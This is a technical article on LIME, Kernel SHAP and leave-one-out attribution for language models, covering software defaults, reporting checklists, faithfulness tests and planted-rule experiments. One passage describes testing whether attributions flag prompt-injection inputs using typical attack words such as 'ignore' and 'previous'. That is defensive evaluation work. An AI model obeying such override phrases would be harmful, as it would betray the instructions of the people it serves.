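According to SHAP's documentation, KernelExplainer has kept only ten features by default since version 0.47.0. At least 90 words of a 100-word prompt therefore score zero, whatever the model does. Using more perturbed prompts doesn't raise this limit.

The effect on the remaining scores can be just as large. Suppose each of the 100 words raises a model's log-odds for "polite" by 0.05 regardless of the other words, so that the full prompt scores 5 points higher than the empty one. The correct Shapley value of each word is then 0.05, and Kernel SHAP without selection would find these values exactly. By default, the software chooses ten words, forces their scores to add up to 5, and gives the other 90 words a score of zero. The ten scores average 0.5, which is ten times the correct value.

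This result violates symmetry, since words with identical effects get different scores. The scores still add up to the right total, but they no longer estimate the Shapley values.

Selection inflates lime's scores as well, for a different reason. Some of lime's masks remove a few words and others remove nearly all of them. A mask that keeps one of the selected words therefore tends to keep more of the other words too, and the surrogate attributes their effects to the ten words it includes. In the politeness example, each selected word gets about 0.36 instead of 0.05. Captum's LIME doesn't have this problem because it keeps or removes each word independently.

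Before version 0.47.0, SHAP's default depended on the length of the prompt. If the budget covered at least 20% of all possible masks, the software kept every feature. Otherwise, it chose how many to keep with the Akaike information criterion, a formula that weighs how well a model fits against its number of terms. This selection began at 14 words. The 12 words of the restaurant sentence have 4,096 masks, and the default budget of 2,072 covers about half of them. An older version therefore scored all 12 words, but the current one gives at least two of them a score of zero.

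This change is easy to miss. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 but don't mention the change, even under breaking changes. A tutorial for the Contextual AI package shows an old warning that the change would come in version 0.29. The GPU software RAPIDS also has a class called KernelExplainer, and its default is still the older `auto` setting.

Setting SHAP's `l1_reg` option to `num_features(100)` scores all 100 words. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* lists 0 and `False` as values that turn off feature selection in a wrapper around the same method. To score every unit in lime, `num_features` should be at least the number of units.

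### Captum's 25 prompts

Captum's Kernel SHAP always uses the full prompt and the empty prompt as its first two samples and gives each a weight of one million. The other 23 samples each have a weight of 1. Captum draws their mask sizes in proportion to the Shapley kernel, so it doesn't need to apply the kernel again in the fit. With enough samples, this procedure estimates Shapley values.

For a 100-word prompt, many surrogates match all 25 results. Captum uses scikit-learn's ordinary linear regression, which returns the surrogate with the smallest sum of squared scores.

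For a model that outputs 1 if a 100-word prompt contains "urgent" and 0 otherwise, the correct Shapley value is 1 for "urgent" and 0 for each of the other 99 words. One of the regression's 25 equations is used to determine the constant, which leaves 24 for the 100 scores. The regression therefore gives "urgent" an average score of only 24/100 = 0.24 over random draws of masks. The remaining 0.76 is distributed among the 99 irrelevant words, some of which get positive scores and some negative.

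"Urgent" would usually still rank first here, because the model depends on nothing else. If ten words each had a tenth of the effect, their scores would be much harder to distinguish from those of the other words.

Captum's default is reasonable when the input is divided into a few large units. Five sentences have only 32 possible masks, and the documentation recommends grouping the input into a small number of features. Captum's example with 16 features uses 200 prompts, or 12.5 per feature. At that ratio, 100 words would require 1,250 prompts.

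### A penalty that depends on the scale

Captum's LIME fits the surrogate with Lasso at a penalty strength of 0.01. When every mask counts equally and keeps each unit half of the time, the variance of each unit's column of ones and zeros is 0.25. Lasso then moves each coefficient towards zero by the penalty divided by this variance:

0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

Any coefficient smaller than 0.04 becomes zero. Apart from sampling noise, this is approximately true in Captum because its kernel is so wide.

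The shift of 0.04 hardly matters for a log probability: a phrase whose removal lowers the log probability of an answer by 6 would score 5.96. It can matter a great deal for a probability, because all the words together can change the target score by at most 1. If the effects of 100 words simply add up and all favour the label, fewer than 25 words can have an effect above 0.04, so at least 76 score zero however many samples are used.

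An older version of Captum's *Lime* manual page gives the default strength as 1.0, which would shift each coefficient by 4. It would also set every score to zero whenever the target is a probability, because no unit's covariance with a number between 0 and 1 can exceed 0.25. Someone who used that default might have concluded that the model ignored the prompt.

Lime's ridge penalty has a fixed strength of 1, so its effect depends on the number of perturbed prompts. With 5,000, it shrinks the score of a single important word in a 100-word prompt by about 0.2%. If the user reduces the number to 50 to save money, it shrinks the score by nearly 20%.

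### Why "LIME with default settings" isn't a procedure

The table compares the defaults on the refund and flag rules by showing the score of each word that matters. Suppose a 100-word prompt has no repeated words, and three of its words trigger a refund only if all three are present. In another prompt, any one of three words triggers a flag. The scores are based on enough masks to remove the sampling noise, and all other settings are the defaults. The ten selected words include the three that matter.

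| Explainer | Refund rule | Flag rule |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| lime | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Captum LIME | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SHAP KernelExplainer | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two versions of LIME give scores for the refund rule that differ by a factor of two. Only lime's scores distinguish the refund rule from the flag rule. Captum's masks remove about half of the words, and with that many words missing, the two rules have the same average effects. The lime package gives more weight to masks that keep most of the prompt, where removing a refund word often changes the decision but removing a flag word rarely does.

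DIANNA's *lime_text* uses the lime package but by default treats each occurrence of a word as a separate unit and replaces removed words with the placeholder. Ferret, also built on lime, uses a masking strategy called "mask" by default. ELI5's surrogate by default has coefficients for pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words, so a word's effect can be spread over several coefficients.

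In a paper, "LIME with default settings" could therefore mean 25 perturbed prompts or 5,000, text that is deleted or replaced with a placeholder, and ten scores or a hundred. Naming the package isn't enough to identify the settings, because the defaults in SHAP and Captum have changed.

### What a paper needs to report

For other people to reproduce an attribution vector, a paper should state:

1. **Software:** the package, its version or commit, the class used and all settings, including those left at their defaults.
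2. **Model:** the exact version, the decoding settings and the number of responses per perturbed prompt.
3. **Target score:** the label or response explained, and whether the number is a probability, log probability, log-odds, logit or similarity. For a similarity, this includes the scalarizer and any model it uses.
4. **Units:** how the software splits the text, whether repeated words share a score and which parts of the prompt stay fixed.
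5. **Removal rule:** what replaces a removed unit, with at least one perturbed prompt exactly as the model received it.
6. **Masks:** how many there are, how the software draws them, whether they include the full and empty prompts, and the random seed.
7. **Weighting kernel:** the complete formula, including any scaling of the distance.
8. **Fit:** the type and strength of the penalty, the constant, the limit on the number of scores and the method of selection. Readers should be able to tell a fitted score of zero from a unit that the software left out.
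9. **Reliability:** the error on masks that the fit didn't use, and how much each score varies between runs.

For the restaurant sentence, a description of the first eight items could read:

> We used LimeTextExplainer from lime, commit fd7eb2e, with bow=False, mask_string="", num_features=12 and random_state=0, and left all other settings at their defaults. By default, LIME uses 5,000 samples, including the full prompt. For each of the other samples, it removed between 1 and 12 words, with each number equally likely. It weighted samples by √exp(−(100D)²/25²), where D is the cosine distance between masks. It selected features by ridge regression with strength 0.01, then fitted a final ridge regression with strength 1 and a constant. We explained the log probability of "Neutral", which we computed once per prompt with a local copy of the named model. We kept the instruction to choose a label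 fixed. Removing "not" produced "I am  sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", with two spaces after "am".

A random seed reproduces the masks but not the responses of a hosted model, and the provider may change or withdraw that model. It is therefore best to publish every mask with its perturbed prompt, the model's response and the target score. Other researchers can then refit the surrogate with a different kernel, penalty or number of features without querying the model again.

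## How well do the scores match what the model responds to?

An attribution vector that others can reproduce from a full record of the settings may still misdescribe the model. Its faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the output depends on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict how the output changes when someone changes the input in specified ways. Validity requires the model's training to have covered inputs changed in those ways. By this definition, perturbation methods fail on validity because the prompts they produce are out-of-distribution, but most tests check only agreement.

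### Removing and restoring the top-ranked words

Two common measures use the k highest-scoring units of a prompt:

comprehensiveness = (target score of the full prompt) − (target score without the top k units)

sufficiency = (target score of the full prompt) − (target score with only the top k units)

A good ranking gives high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it ranks highest should lower the target score. It also gives low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should leave the score nearly unchanged. Researchers usually average each measure over several values of k.

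Deletion and insertion curves extend the idea to the whole prompt. A deletion curve tracks the target score as units are removed one at a time, from the highest-scoring unit to the lowest. An insertion curve tracks it as units are added to an empty prompt in the same order. The scores match the model's behavior better when the area under the deletion curve is small and the area under the insertion curve is large.

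Take the mixed case, where a refund requires "receipt attached" and at least one of "arrived broken" and "wrong colour". The table compares a sensible ranking with its reverse:

| Ranking | Target score during deletion | Area | Target score during insertion | Area |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Receipt, broken, colour | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Colour, broken, receipt | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 |

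These tests use only the order of the scores, not their size. In the refund and flag cases, every order produces the same curves, so the tests can't distinguish leave-one-out's scores from Kernel SHAP's.

Infidelity, another measure, does depend on size. It removes random sets of units, predicts each drop in the target score by adding up the scores of the removed units, and averages the squared errors. But the winner can depend on how much the test removes. In the refund case, removing any number of phrases lowers the target score by 1:

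| Phrases removed | Leave-one-out predicts | Squared error | Kernel SHAP predicts | Squared error |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

### Tests that repeat the method's own intervention

The leave-one-out score of the top-ranked word is, by definition, the comprehensiveness of removing that word. If the model's output is deterministic, no other ranking can score higher than leave-one-out on a test that deletes one word. LIME and Kernel SHAP also compute their scores by deleting words, but they delete many at once.

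The overlap between the scoring method and the deletion test matters most when the deletion itself confuses the model. For example, deleting "good" from "The soup was not good." leaves a fragment. If the fragment confuses the model, "good" gets a high score, and a deletion test confirms that score by producing the same fragment again.

Changing the removal rule makes a test more independent but may also change the result. *ICE* (2026) tests attention and gradient methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and concludes that measured faithfulness depends on how the test removes words. Pham and colleagues found the same when they compared deletion with BERT's replacements. MExGen's fidelity experiment showed a similar bias towards whichever scalarizer the test used.

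Comparing the scores with human rationales avoids this circularity. People mark the words that justify the correct label, and the test counts how many of the top-ranked words they marked. But this measures how plausible an explanation is to people, and as with LIME-LLM's results, a method can match human judgement even if the model relies on something else.

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by instructing or training a model to follow an artificial rule. They check that the model follows it, then test whether the attribution method finds the words in the rule. The 2016 LIME tests were similar but used classifiers simple enough to read directly.

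### 86 planted rules

Delaunay's code-word experiment, a test of this kind, covered five decision models fine-tuned from Qwen3.5: Tev1-0.8B, Tev1-4B, Nimble-9B, Clef-Flash-9B and Clef-27B. Decision models return probabilities over fixed options in a single step. The number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

In each of the 86 cases, the question included a rule that the model should rate a routine medical note as "immediate" if it contained certain code words. The explanation methods removed words only from the note, so the rule stayed intact.

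A single code word triggered the rule in 16 cases. Either of two code words could trigger it in another 16, and any of three could in 12. A further 16 cases required two code words together. The remaining 26 tested changes in capitalisation and decoys, such as "velvety" alongside "velvet".

Each model answered a three-way question and a yes-or-no question about every note, for a total of 172 evaluations per model. Clef-27B followed the rule in 96.5% of them, the three mid-sized models in 88.4% to 94.2%, and Tev1-0.8B in 33.7%. Delaunay explained only the answers from the four smaller models that followed the rule.

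LIME and Kernel SHAP each used up to 512 masks. Delaunay fit Kernel SHAP's regression to the same model outputs twice, once using the predicted answer's probability as the target score and once using its log-odds. Feature selection was off, so every word could get a score.

If a rule had three active code words, the test checked what share of the three top-ranked words were code words, and likewise for one or two:

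| Rule | Evaluations | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP, probability | Kernel SHAP, log-odds |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One code word, capitals changed | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One code word and a decoy | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 26 | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Either of two | 28 | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
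| Any of three | 28 | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |

Leave-one-out did as well, or nearly as well, as the methods that need more computation, except when the code words were redundant. In that case, Kernel SHAP was clearly better and found all the code words using ordinary probabilities. Switching to log-odds did not help find code words under any of the rules.

LIME may have done poorly on the three-word rule because it gives more weight to masks that keep most of the note. Those masks usually leave another code word in place, so removing one has little effect, and noise can easily rank irrelevant words highest.

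The test has weaknesses too. The table must cover only a subset of the evaluations that followed the rule, because it includes 148, while the reported percentages imply about 529 across the four models. The paper describes the 148 as all the evaluations that followed the rule.

The notes may also be less varied than the counts suggest. A random ranking found 40.5% of the code words under the three-word rule and none under the either-of-two rule, a difference that would be very unlikely with 28 independent random rankings for each rule.

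Planted rules are also easy to detect. Removing a single code word typically lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, whereas an ordinary judgement may depend slightly on many words. A method may therefore pass this test and still miss subtler effects, though failing it makes the method hard to trust when evidence is redundant.

### Distinguishing "any one" from "all"

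Finding the right words does not reveal how they combine. Kernel SHAP gives each phrase 1/3 in both the refund and flag cases, but a score for each pair of phrases can separate them. For two units A and B, the interaction is

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

where v is the target score when only the listed units are present. A positive value means that the units achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that they are partly redundant. When there are other units, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the sets of other units that could be present.

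The sign of the index distinguishes the two rules. In the refund case, any pair of phrases has an interaction of 0 without the third phrase and 1 with it, so the index is 1/2. In the flag case, the interactions are −1 and 0, so the index is −1/2.

Delaunay calculated such interactions for the top-ranked words of each note, using at most 64 further model calls. The table shows how often the index identified the right pairs and gave them the right sign:

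| Rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Either of two | 82.1% | 100.0% |
| Any of three | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two | 100.0% | 92.0% |

Using log-odds instead of probabilities helped substantially when any one word was enough to satisfy the rule. For the three-word rule, successes rose from 16 to 25 out of 28. Delaunay attributes the improvement to the fact that probabilities near 1 have little room to move.

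When the rule required both code words, scores computed from probabilities did slightly better than scores computed from log-odds. The probability is close to zero unless both words are present, and log-odds magnify tiny fluctuations near zero. Someone who doesn't know which kind of rule to expect can calculate both versions of the scores from the same model outputs.

An estimate that needs less computation measures a pair's interaction only while all the other words are present. It identified the three-word rule in 1 of 28 evaluations on either scale, because the third code word keeps the answer the same whether or not the other two are present.

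### The same methods on ordinary text

Delaunay also explained 100 inputs to Tev1-0.8B without a planted rule. Some were sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The others were artificial triage notes with known warning signs.

The table shows the results for e-SNLI's three-way question. Higher values are better in every column. The last column gives the share of top-ranked words that at least two of three annotators marked, counting only inputs the model classified correctly.

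| Method | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Comprehensiveness, placeholder | Insertion area | Marked by people |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.790 | 59.1% |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.746 | 57.5% |
| Kernel SHAP, probability | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 56.5% |
| Kernel SHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.740 | 56.5% |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.493 | 21.6% |

All four methods clearly beat a random ranking, but the best method depended on the test. Leave-one-out was worst on comprehensiveness but best on insertion and human agreement. On the triage notes, it also placed the largest share of its top-ranked words in the sentences with warning signs (55.1%, against 50.0% for LIME and about 48% for each version of Kernel SHAP).

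Replacing words with a mask placeholder instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness for every attribution method but raised it for random rankings. The placeholder apparently disturbs the model whichever word it replaces. Log-odds Kernel SHAP's lead over random rankings shrank from 0.47 to 0.30, so deletion better distinguished important words from unimportant ones.

Scoring subword tokens instead of words changed each method's comprehensiveness by at most 0.02. For these models, using words makes the explanations easier to read with almost no loss in comprehensiveness.

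On e-SNLI's yes-or-no question, Kernel SHAP did better with probabilities than with log-odds (0.563 against 0.497). A comparison across four models found no significant difference between the two versions when the test measured the drop in probability. The log-odds version did better when the test measured the drop in log-odds, but that test favours the version that uses the same measure.

Delaunay compared word rankings from 512 masks with rankings from 1,024 on ten inputs. The average rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.86 across LIME and both versions of Kernel SHAP, so the order of the less important words had not fully stabilized at 512 masks.

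One of the triage notes shows why even planting warning signs doesn't establish which words the model uses. The patient had been seizing for over five minutes and had very low blood pressure. Kernel SHAP gave "seizing" a score of 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22, but "emergency" came from the opening sentence, which said only that the patient had come to the emergency department. The test counts the score for "emergency" as a mistake, but the score is correct if the model does respond to that word.

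The same problem affects a test on prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Delaunay checked whether the top-ranked words in explanations of Clef-Flash-9B were on a list of typical attack words, such as "ignore" and "previous". Leave-one-out did best, with 32.8% of its top-ranked words on the list, ahead of Kernel SHAP with log-odds (22.8%) and with probabilities (8.7%). But the model may have recognised the attacks by words that weren't on the list.

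### A comparison on six small language models

Results for decision models, which write no text, may not carry over to models that generate an answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares attribution methods on six text-generating models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The target score is the log probability of a fixed response.

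The comparison includes LIME and leave-one-out, but not Kernel SHAP. Its SHAP method is Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at points between a baseline and the real input, so it needs full access to the model. The other methods are input times gradient, the paper's own method, and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives.

The paper's method resembles leave-one-out with a conditional expectation. To score a token, it compares the probability of the response under the original prompt with the average probability when other tokens take that position, weighted by the model's probability for each token there. The method has no settings to choose, but it can take hours of GPU time because it tries the whole vocabulary.

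The new method was usually best or close to best on infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is weak evidence for a general ranking because the paper used only seven prompts and presents the results as charts without significance tests. It also doesn't report how many samples LIME used. Its deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, which resembles the new method's intervention.

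A single follow-up experiment is more informative because the researchers derived a prediction from the scores and tested it on a new prompt. Llama 3.2 1B had given a muddled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", and the second token of that word had a negative score. The calculation showed that the model preferred a token that would have completed "Sentence". The answer became more coherent when the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", although one success doesn't validate the method.

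### Stability under small edits

Another test checks whether an explanation stays much the same when the text changes slightly. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoder models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Encoders read the whole text at once and are often used as classifiers, while decoders, which include most chat models, predict the next token.

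The researchers edited texts by adding typos, deleting or reordering words, substituting synonyms, or translating them into German and back. They computed leave-one-out scores before and after each edit. They measured the flip rate, or how often the top-ranked word changed, on 64,800 cases from two datasets of film reviews and one of news articles.

| Model | Parameters | Average flip rate |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
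| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% |

The decoders' average flip rate was 73% lower than the encoders'. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. But the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the effects of architecture and size.

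The way they measured flips makes the gap harder to interpret:

- **Positions.** As written, the formula compares the position of the top-ranked word. Deleting an earlier word could therefore count as a flip even if the same word stays on top. Word deletion had the highest flip rate for encoders, at 83.4%.
- **Unavoidable flips.** Some edits delete the top-ranked word itself, and then the explanation has to change.
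- **Ties.** The leftmost word wins a tie. If a model is so confident that no single deletion changes the recorded probability, every word scores zero and the leftmost word comes first before and after the edit. Some of the decoders' stability may come from such ties.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME, but only on 180 cases with BERT and one set of film reviews. Its flip rate was 74.4%, compared with 58.9% for leave-one-out on the same cases. Some of LIME's flips may be sampling noise, because it draws random masks. The experiment doesn't show how stable LIME is on decoder models.

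A stable explanation is also not necessarily faithful, as the researchers point out. A method that always chose the first word of the prompt would be very stable but reveal nothing about the model. Conversely, if correcting a typo makes a model rely on a different word, a faithful explanation has to change.

### When LIME and SHAP agree

Two methods can disagree even when both are stable. Krishna et al. found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners settle these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb (reported in Patel, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 2026).

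Delaunay's planted rules let us calculate how much LIME and Kernel SHAP agree. With probabilities, Kernel SHAP's top-ranked words were exactly the code words in every evaluation, so LIME's success rate is also its average overlap with Kernel SHAP's top-ranked words. The overlap was complete or almost complete when every code word was necessary, but fell to 89.3% when either of two code words was enough and to 57.1% when any of three was enough. Averaging these rates would hide the differences. The rates don't measure agreement on the order of less important words or the size of the scores.

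In the note about the seizing patient, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the same four words highest, in the same order. But "insists", from a sentence about a relative who wanted the patient seen first, scored −0.01 with LIME and +0.05 with Kernel SHAP. Both values are small, so the difference in sign could be noise.

Comparing repeated runs of the same method first can help tell disagreement from noise. Patel did this on a random forest that predicts people's income, using 1,500 coalition samples for Kernel SHAP and 5,000 perturbed inputs for LIME. Patel replaced exact ages with a few age groups and checked whether this changed the score for age more than changing the random seed did. It did in all six versions for Kernel SHAP, but in only two for LIME, whose scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats. Although Patel didn't test a language model, the same check works for any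 attribution method that uses random samples.

Agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP doesn't prove that their scores are correct, because the two methods share most of their procedure. If both use deletion and the same target score, the broken text that deletion leaves can distort both sets of scores in the same way. Both methods also summarise the model with one number per unit. For example, a model might flag a message only if it contains exactly one of two phrases. In a message with both, Kernel SHAP and equally weighted LIME give each phrase a score of 0, even though removing either one would trigger the flag.

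LIME and Kernel SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. In the refund case, equally weighted LIME gives 1/4 and Kernel SHAP gives 1/3, and both values are exact.

### Models' own accounts of their reasons

Researchers can also ask a model to explain its answer and compare that explanation with the attribution scores. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues made this comparison for four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025). The models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance professional's licence would lapse. Each prompt listed the features of one case, such as a company's sales or a borrower's income.

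The researchers used the SHAP library's PermutationExplainer with four permutations per case, not Kernel SHAP. They explained 250 cases from each dataset, which took about 440 model calls per case for the loan data. They classified a feature's effect as neutral if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was between −0.1 and 0.1, positive if the correlation was higher, and negative if it was lower.

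Each model answered separate prompts about whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the task. The table shows how often its answer matched the SHAP classification, averaged over the three datasets. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

| Model | Answer only | Answer with a short explanation |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
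| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models know little about how they make their predictions. They suggest that the models judge a feature by the words in its name, such as "profit", rather than by its effect on their own estimates. The results do show that a model's general statements about a feature may not match the model's behaviour.

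But these results don't show that a model misreported its reasons for a particular prediction, because the researchers never asked about one. They also didn't mention the model's own estimates in the question, so a model could reasonably answer from general knowledge of finance. The phrase "positive impact on the classification task" could even mean that the feature is useful.

The SHAP classification can also be wrong. If both very low and very high values of a feature raise the estimated risk, the correlation may be near zero, so the feature counts as neutral despite its large effect. The scores also depend on the five typical cases the researchers used to fill in missing values, and on only four permutations.

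Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, asked about individual answers instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o read a passage, answered a question about it, and listed the keywords that had helped them. The researchers used no SHAP estimator. They applied a variant of leave-one-out that needs 16 calls per question:

1. Split the passage into three parts and find those that are sufficient for a correct answer on their own.
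2. Split each sufficient part into five groups of words.
3. Replace one group at a time with an underscore. If the answer becomes wrong, that group is necessary.

Half of the score depends on whether the model named a keyword from a sufficient part, and the other half on the share of necessary groups that contained a keyword the model named. On the 62 questions where the procedure worked with both models, GPT-4o averaged 0.691 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.653. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis call these results preliminary. The gap is small for 62 questions, and it is hard to say whether either score is high without a comparison with randomly chosen keywords.

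The method also penalises some accurate accounts. A keyword that spans two groups counts for neither. If a part states the answer twice, there may be no single necessary group, and then the procedure has nothing to compare the keywords with. It produced an explanation for only 100 of GPT-3.5's 224 correct answers and 149 of GPT-4o's 227.

When a model's stated reason conflicts with the scores, a targeted experiment is more useful than either alone. Suppose a model says it granted a refund because of the receipt, but "receipt attached" scores close to zero. One can remove every mention of the receipt, rerun the model several times, and count the refunds. If refunds become rare, the model was right that the receipt mattered, and the score may have been low because another sentence repeated the information. If refunds are as common as before, the receipt wasn't necessary, though it could still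 have been one of several reasons that were each enough.

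## What do the scores allow one to say about the model's behaviour?

Each target score behind an attribution vector is a fact about the model's output for a particular text. The vector reduces these scores to one number per unit, which loses detail, so it supports only some of the claims commonly made about the model's behaviour.

### "The output depended on this word"

A nonzero leave-one-out score or exact Shapley value shows only that adding the unit changed the target score in at least one prompt, which may look quite unlike the original. Both are calculated from the changes in the target score when the unit is added to other units, so if all these changes were zero, both would be zero.

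Suppose a shop's model grants a refund if a message contains "receipt attached", or if it contains "still sealed" without "bought on sale". A customer's message contains all three phrases. The receipt alone guarantees the refund, and "still sealed" can't help because the item was on sale. Yet the exact Shapley values are 5/6 for "receipt attached", 1/3 for "still sealed" and −1/6 for "bought on sale". The 1/3 comes entirely from the case where both other phrases are missing. Leave-one-out, which removes one phrase at a time from the full message, gives scores of 1, 0 and 0 respectively.

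*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such results are possible for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. By this definition, only the receipt is relevant here. The paper also shows that an irrelevant feature can even score as more important than a relevant one.

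LIME needs more caution, because it can give a nonzero score to a unit that never affects the output. Suppose a refund requires "arrived broken" and "receipt attached", and the message also contains "kind regards", which has no effect on the output. With all eight masks, no penalty and a kernel width of 0.5, LIME's scores are 0.69, 0.69 and 0.05. The third score isn't zero because a linear surrogate can't reproduce the rule exactly, and a small third coefficient slightly reduces its weighted error. Kernel SHAP's scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

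If the model samples its responses at random, the claim also needs a statistical test. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace a token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and sample several responses to each version. They then check whether the original responses differ more from the new ones than from one another. In one example, a request for legal advice, the responses were sensitive to a person's name, which would justify a closer look.

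Running many such tests produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every 100 tokens that the model ignores would appear to matter. The test can also miss important words because it replaces them with near neighbours. For example, replacing "good" with "great" leaves a review positive, although deleting "good" might not.

### "A zero means the word was ignored"

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

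Cancelling effects and software settings can both produce a score of zero. A zero also covers only effects on the target score. Suppose a customer ends an English message with "merci d'avance", and the model grants the refund but replies in French. If the target score is the probability of a refund and the phrase never changes it, leave-one-out and exact Kernel SHAP give the phrase a score of zero, even though it determined the language of the reply.

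If the output is deterministic, a leave-one-out score of zero shows that removing this unit from this prompt leaves the target score unchanged. Showing that the model ignores the unit regardless of which other units are present requires comparing every pair of masks that differ only in that unit. A 12-word prompt has 2,048 such pairs for each word, and a single pair with different outputs would refute the claim.

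### "Removing the word would change the answer"

Leave-one-out directly tests whether removing a phrase changes the model's decision. We can't infer this from a Shapley value, because a phrase can score 1/3 whether its removal reverses the decision or changes nothing.

Even without interactions, one has to compare a feature's score with the model's margin to tell whether removing the feature would change the answer. In the earlier triage example, each warning sign added 5 to the log-odds of "urgent", and the note with both signs had log-odds of 8. Removing one sign leaves log-odds of 3, or a 95% probability of "urgent", so the answer would almost certainly stay the same.

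If the target score is a linear function of the mask, exact scores predict the effect of any removal. Han and colleagues treat recovering a linear model as a sanity check for explanation methods. For any other model, it is safer to make the edit and measure the effect.

A positive score for a feature also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x and the output both average 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a score of 2. But 2 is the maximum output, so any change to x would lower it. Similarly, one "please" in a prompt might make a model more helpful, while ten might make it less helpful.

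### What the scores say about causes

Scores based on edited prompts, such as those from LIME, leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP with a fixed baseline, summarise the causal effects of the edits. The experimenter changes the prompt and keeps the model and its settings fixed, so any change in the output beyond random variation is due to the edit.

Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. The warning applies to scores based on conditional expectations, where a word can get credit for making another word likely, and to any claim about the events a prompt describes. Suppose deleting "arrived by ambulance" from a medical note lowers a model's estimate of the patient's risk. The phrase affected the estimate even though arriving by ambulance didn't make the patient ill.

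The scores also don't reveal the computation inside the model, so they can't support claims about how it reasons. One model might check for each of the three refund phrases in turn, while another counts the phrases and compares the total with three. Both produce the same outputs for all eight masks, so every method that only changes the prompt gives them the same scores.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts questions about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Two of its questions are whether editing a model's weights changes its behaviour as intended, and whether the same input would have led to a different output if the parameters had encoded different knowledge. Masking the input doesn't change the parameters, so it can't answer either question.

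Even claims about inputs and outputs assume an ordinary model, since someone can build a model that makes such explanations misleading.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether scores can reveal how a model would respond if one feature changed. Their main theorem covers all attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline inputs.
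- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were explained alone.

Exact Kernel SHAP has both properties, and so does the gradient-based method integrated gradients. LIME and leave-one-out are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

In the theorem, a user who sees only the scores must choose between two descriptions of the model, for example that its output rises or that it falls as a certain feature increases within some range around its current value. No rule for choosing can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule has at least a 0.7 probability of recognising each model whose output rises, there is some model whose output falls that the rule has at least a 0.7 probability of getting wrong.

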